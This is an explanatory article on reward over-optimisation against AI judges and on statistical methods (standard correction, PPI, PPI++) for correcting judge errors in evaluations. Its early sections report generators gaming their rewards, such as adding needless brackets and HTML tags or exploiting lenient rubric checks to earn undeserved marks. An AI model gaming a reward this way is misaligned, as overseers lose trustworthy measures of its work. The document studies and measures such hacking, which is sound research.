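*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the point where raising the judge's reward starts to reduce the true reward. Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this in 2022. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a generator against a small model's scores and checked the results with the gold model.

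The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described this using the distance d between the optimised generator and the original one. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The gold score was approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection,

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

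where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the small model's errors eat it up. For best-of-N selection, the curve peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β.

For best-of-N selection, d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly as N increases. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be 0.83 with 10 candidates, peak at 1.00 with about 150, and fall to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move the generator much further from where it started. In these experiments, it required a larger change than best-of-N selection both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise.

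Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold model was itself an imperfect stand-in for people, so the study measures how two models' scores diverge under optimisation, and the size of the effect could differ with human judgements.

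Training against a judge that writes verdicts can also raise the generator's marks without making it more accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a generator trained on school maths problems, with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters giving marks from 1 to 5. The marks rose sharply, but the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked early. The generator had begun adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags, which earned it undeserved marks even though the judge was given the correct answer. Penalising large changes from the original generator prevented the worst of this. The paper's own method, which penalises training steps with steep gradients, did the same and gave higher final accuracy.

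A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited by the model it is used to train. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two related judges. The generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The researchers had first taught the generator to produce the exploitable answers occasionally, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation.

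### Rubrics as rewards

Dividing a judgement into specific criteria makes a reward easier to inspect, but a generator can still exploit individual criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the same criteria.

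Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's soon levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
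|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So by the end of training, the panel rejected most of what GPT-4o-mini counted as new progress on the medical questions. The panel can also be wrong, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, support its verdict. The generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on that test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same extent.

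The 53,447 wrong credits were split about evenly among three kinds. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Training mostly produced more of the same kinds of error.

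The researchers also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the generator write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The judge's own score did not reveal the problem.

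A better judge can't correct a poor list of criteria. Even with the stronger judge, models that followed the criteria preferred the trained generator's answers, while models that judged the answers as a whole preferred the original generator's. The trained generator's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including something, so training did little to reward the generator for leaving anything out.

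### Training on a validator's verdicts

If a plan validator gives the reward, a generator can't earn full marks with a plan that only looks valid. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3 1.7B in this way on ten kinds of planning problem. It first learned from example plans for one pass through the data, after which 51.9% of its plans were valid. Without this preparation, it would have produced too few valid plans to learn from. The researchers then rewarded it according to the verdicts of VAL, the validator used in the Blocksworld experiments:

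| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid and reaches the goal | 1 |
| The plan can be carried out but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| An action's preconditions do not hold | −0.1 |
| The plan is malformed or fails in another way | 0 |

After half a pass of training with rewards from the validator VAL, 80.1% of the model's plans were valid. Training only on example plans in the standard format gave 75.2% after two passes and 82.9% after three. VAL rewarded valid plans even when they differed from the examples. This helped in Blocksworld, where 92% of the model's plans were valid after training with VAL, compared with 4% after three passes of copying examples in the same compact notation. In a parking problem, however, training with VAL gave only 14% valid plans, against 62% for copying. Each pass with VAL also took about five times as long.

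The validator's verdicts were exact, but the researchers still had to choose a score for each one. Under their scheme, a malformed plan scores higher than a well-formed plan with one impossible action, and a plan that breaks no rules but doesn't reach the goal gets a small positive score. A generator could exploit this scoring, although the reported success rates count only plans that reach the goal.

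On two kinds of problem that were not in the training data, the model produced no valid plans. Its actions mostly met their preconditions, but the plans looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The versions trained only on examples failed in the same way, so the small reward for wandering is probably not the cause. This was one small model tested on only two new kinds of problem, but its failure shows that a reward with no false acceptances doesn't ensure that a model's learning will carry over to new tasks.

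## How can a judge's errors be measured and corrected?

A small set of ground-truth labels can correct a success rate estimated from thousands of a judge's verdicts, if the judge makes the same kinds of error on the labelled cases as on the unlabelled ones. However, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels needed.

### The standard correction

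If a share p of candidates is correct, the observed rate (the share that the judge accepts) is on average p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR), where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models used as judges.

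For example, if a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 accepts 600 of 1,000 plans, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70, or 57.1%. As a check, this judge would accept about 514 of 571 correct plans and about 86 of 429 incorrect ones, or 600 in total.

The raw rate is about 3 points too high here. With this judge, it overstates true rates below two thirds and understates those above. For example, a planner that was right 90% of the time would appear to be right 83% of the time.

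The formula cannot be used if TPR + TNR = 1, because the verdicts then contain no information. It can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example accepted only 15% of plans, the corrected rate would be −7%, which one would have to set to zero.

### How the interval widens

The two error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from 200 randomly chosen plans with ground-truth labels, of which 114 are correct and 86 incorrect. Let a be the observed rate, N the number of verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and incorrect labelled plans. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

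[a(1 − a)/N + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

With 1,000 verdicts, the raw rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of 3.0 points. The correction divides by 0.7, which widens the margin to 4.3 points. Including the uncertainty in the judge's error rates widens it to 8.1 points, so the corrected interval runs from 49% to 65%. More verdicts reduce only the uncertainty in the raw rate, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 6.9 points.

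The paper's interval also includes minor adjustments for small samples. In simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, it contained the true rate about as often as intended, 95% of the time. For all but a few true rates, the interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate. With real votes on chatbot answers and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

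Choosing which candidates to label can help. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of candidates, and its error rate is small but twice as high on incorrect candidates as on correct ones, the best mix to label is about 3.3 incorrect candidates for every correct one.

### When labels alone do better

Someone with 200 labeled plans could also ignore the judge and count how many of them are correct. In the example, this gives a margin of error of 6.9 points, smaller than the 8.1 points from the correction with 1,000 verdicts.

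With many labels and unlimited verdicts, the correction is at least as precise as the labels alone when

p(1 − p) ≥ [p·TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)·TNR(1 − TNR)] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

In the example, both sides equal 0.245, so this judge would only break even. A judge whose two rates are equal cannot help at any true rate if those rates are below 85.4%. If both are 90%, it helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

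None of the seven judges the paper tested on chatbot votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

### Prediction-powered inference

The standard correction wastes information because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, though they are also direct evidence of the success rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labels for both purposes. It takes the share of the large set that the judge marks as successful and adds the average of ground truth minus verdict on the labelled set.

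Suppose another sample of 200 labelled plans contains 110 correct ones, and the judge accepts 117 of the 200. The judge overstates the share of correct plans in this sample by 3.5 points (58.5% against 55%), so the PPI estimate is 60% minus 3.5 points, or 56.5%.

A refinement, PPI++, starts from the labels and uses the judge only as far as it is informative:

estimate = true rate in sample + λ (judge's rate on large set − judge's rate in sample).

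Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses the labels alone. In the example, the best value is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 55% + 0.6 × 1.5%, or 55.9%. The estimate rises from 55% because the judge accepted a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

The table shows the margins of error that the formulas give for a true rate of 57.1%, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels.

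| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts (biased by 2.9 points) | 3.0 points |
| Standard correction | 8.1 points |
| Labels alone | 6.9 points |
| PPI | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.2 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the standard correction. It also proves that when verdicts are binary (right or wrong), no method in a broad class improves on PPI++ with the best λ.

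The proofs for prediction-powered inference (PPI) require the labelled candidates to be a random sample of those under evaluation. The standard correction only needs the judge's two error rates to be the same in both sets. Suppose someone reuses an old labelled set in which 90% of the plans are correct and the judge accepts 83%. PPI adds the 7-point difference to the judge's 60% acceptance rate on the new plans and gives 67%, while the standard correction gives the true rate of 57.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the standard correction for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

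### Reusing the correction for a new generator

The standard correction uses the judge's measured error rates, but rates measured on one generator may not apply to a new one. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer errors from strong generators.

Suppose a new, stronger generator writes plans whose flaws are harder to see. Half of its plans are correct, and the judge still accepts 90% of those but now rejects only half of the incorrect ones. The observed rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. With the old TNR of 0.8, the correction gives (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 71.4%, which is slightly further from the true rate of 50% than the uncorrected 70%. The new generator also appears to be 14 points better than the old one's 57.1%, when it is actually 7 points worse.

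Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of this error:

bias = [p·(change in TPR) − (1 − p)·(change in TNR)] / J,

where J is the old TPR + TNR − 1. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 21.4 points. A weak judge has a small J, which magnifies any change in its error rates.

Fiedler also found such a reversal with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and judges decided whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing that answer. On the biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

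| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Standard correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Standard correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

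Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma as well turned Gemma's small lead in biology into a large and apparently certain deficit. Measuring each model's rates separately took twice as many labels and gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated the lead. The verdicts on Gemma's biology answers were almost uninformative (J was 0.09), so PPI++ relied mostly on the labelled sample, which had probably favoured Gemma by chance.

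Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and treating a clear difference between models as a warning. The difference was clear in biology but within the margin of error in maths, where the shared correction still gave a misleading result.

Comparing J can also miss the problem. If a judge becomes more lenient with a new generator, so that its TPR rises by 0.1 and its TNR falls by 0.1, J does not change. With a J of 0.7, the formula above still gives a bias of 14 points. Comparing the two rates separately is safer, but it requires labels for the new generator, which reusing the correction was meant to avoid collecting.

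A judge's uncorrected verdicts can rank strong models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the 80 plus 15 more. Both share the judge's mistakes on the rest. The judge gives A 95 points and B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, proves that this reversal happens whenever the models get everything right that the judge does, and more. Yet a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time ranked models almost perfectly, because its errors were random and did not depend on which model it was judging.

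### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

The same paper proves a limit on how many labels a correction can save. Suppose the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation succeeds. Then no unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average, can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

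The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased estimate has lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. With unlimited verdicts, the variance of PPI++ is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and ground truth, each counted as 0 or 1. A set of n labels used with the judge is therefore as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels used without it.

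It remains to show that ρ² is at most 1/2. The paper does this with calculus, but there is a shorter argument:

1. A judge that accepted everything would be right a share b of the time. Each rejection improves on this if the candidate is incorrect and makes it worse if the candidate is correct. Since the real judge is right no more often than b, at least half of the candidates it rejects are correct.
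2. At least half of the candidates it accepts must also be correct. Otherwise, it would be wrong more than half the time overall.
3. Let r be the share of correct candidates among those with a given verdict. The variance that remains once the verdict is known is the average of r(1 − r). Since r is at least 1/2 for both verdicts, r(1 − r) is at least (1 − r)/2, and the average is at least (1 − b)/2.
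4. The total variance is b(1 − b), which is at most 1 − b. So at least half of the variance remains, and ρ² is at most 1/2.

A judge can fall far short of the limit. Suppose a generator is right on 900 of 1,000 problems, and the judge accepts 828 of the correct answers and rejects 70 of the 100 incorrect ones. The judge is right 89.8% of the time, but 72 of its 142 rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.28, so the judge saves at most 28% of the labels.

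### Measured savings

In the paper's experiments, the gain from using a judge rarely reached a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the best possible gain stayed below two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

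Judging each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately changed little. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude model, the gain was below two in every subject, and when Claude judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six. Using the probability that a judge assigns to an answer, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, but not for models at or above the judge's own level.

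### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's main assumption is that the judge is right no more often than the generator. This is reasonable when judging and solving are about equally hard, but a judge with a reference answer, or with tools to open the files an agent produced, may be right much more often. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the generator, and the generator is right at least half the time, the paper's limit becomes 2/ε. For a generator that is wrong 20% of the time and a judge that is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is a factor of 20. A particular judge's greatest possible gain can be lower than this limit. The judge in the first example is right 86% of the time about a generator that is right 57% of the time, and its greatest possible gain is still exactly two.

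The theorem as stated doesn't apply when the generator is right less than half the time, as may happen on very hard tasks. But the short argument also works in reverse, so the limit of two still holds for any judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than a judge that rejects everything.

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has a small bias but a lower variance. It estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when candidates were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but the method still needs some labels.

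### Testing a claim with a judge

Sometimes a judge is used to test whether a system meets a standard, such as failing less than 10% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that standard into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. If a judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of successes, it will flag 13.5% of the outputs of a system that fails 10% of the time (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5%).

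To keep the risk of wrongly passing a system at about 5%, the share of outputs the judge flags must be clearly below 13.5%. With 10,000 verdicts and exactly known error rates, the limit is 12.9%. If the error rates are estimated from 200 labels, including 20 failures, the paper's formula lowers the limit to 10.8%. A system that really fails 7% of the time would have about 11% of its outputs flagged, so it would meet the 12.9% limit but typically just miss the 10.8% limit. In the paper's experiments, prediction-powered inference (PPI) usually recognised good systems more often than this method did, but no practical method matched a test with known error rates.

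The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges and tested for differences between systems that were equally good. On rating scales, false findings of a difference were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, consistent bias looks like a real difference when the judge has little random error. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

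Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge, and dropping it if ρ² is below 0.2. A judge that is no more accurate than the generator has a ρ² of at most 0.5, so it can meet the 0.4 threshold, but only narrowly.

### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both give checklists for publishing results that depend on a judge. Together, they call for:

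- the exact version of the judge, its prompt and its settings;
- whether the results are raw or corrected, and by which method;
- how many candidates have ground-truth labels, how the researchers chose them, who labelled them and how well the labellers agreed;
- whether the researchers tuned the judge on separate data, since adjusting a prompt to fit the labelled candidates makes the judge look better than it is;
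- whether the labels come from each generator or only from one;
- the judge's TPR and TNR for each generator, with intervals;
- ρ² and the number of labels that the judge's verdicts are effectively worth;
- an interval for the final result, and which sources of uncertainty it includes.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen labels for each system being compared. If the judge is weak or its error rates differ between generators, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method that gives the most favourable result.
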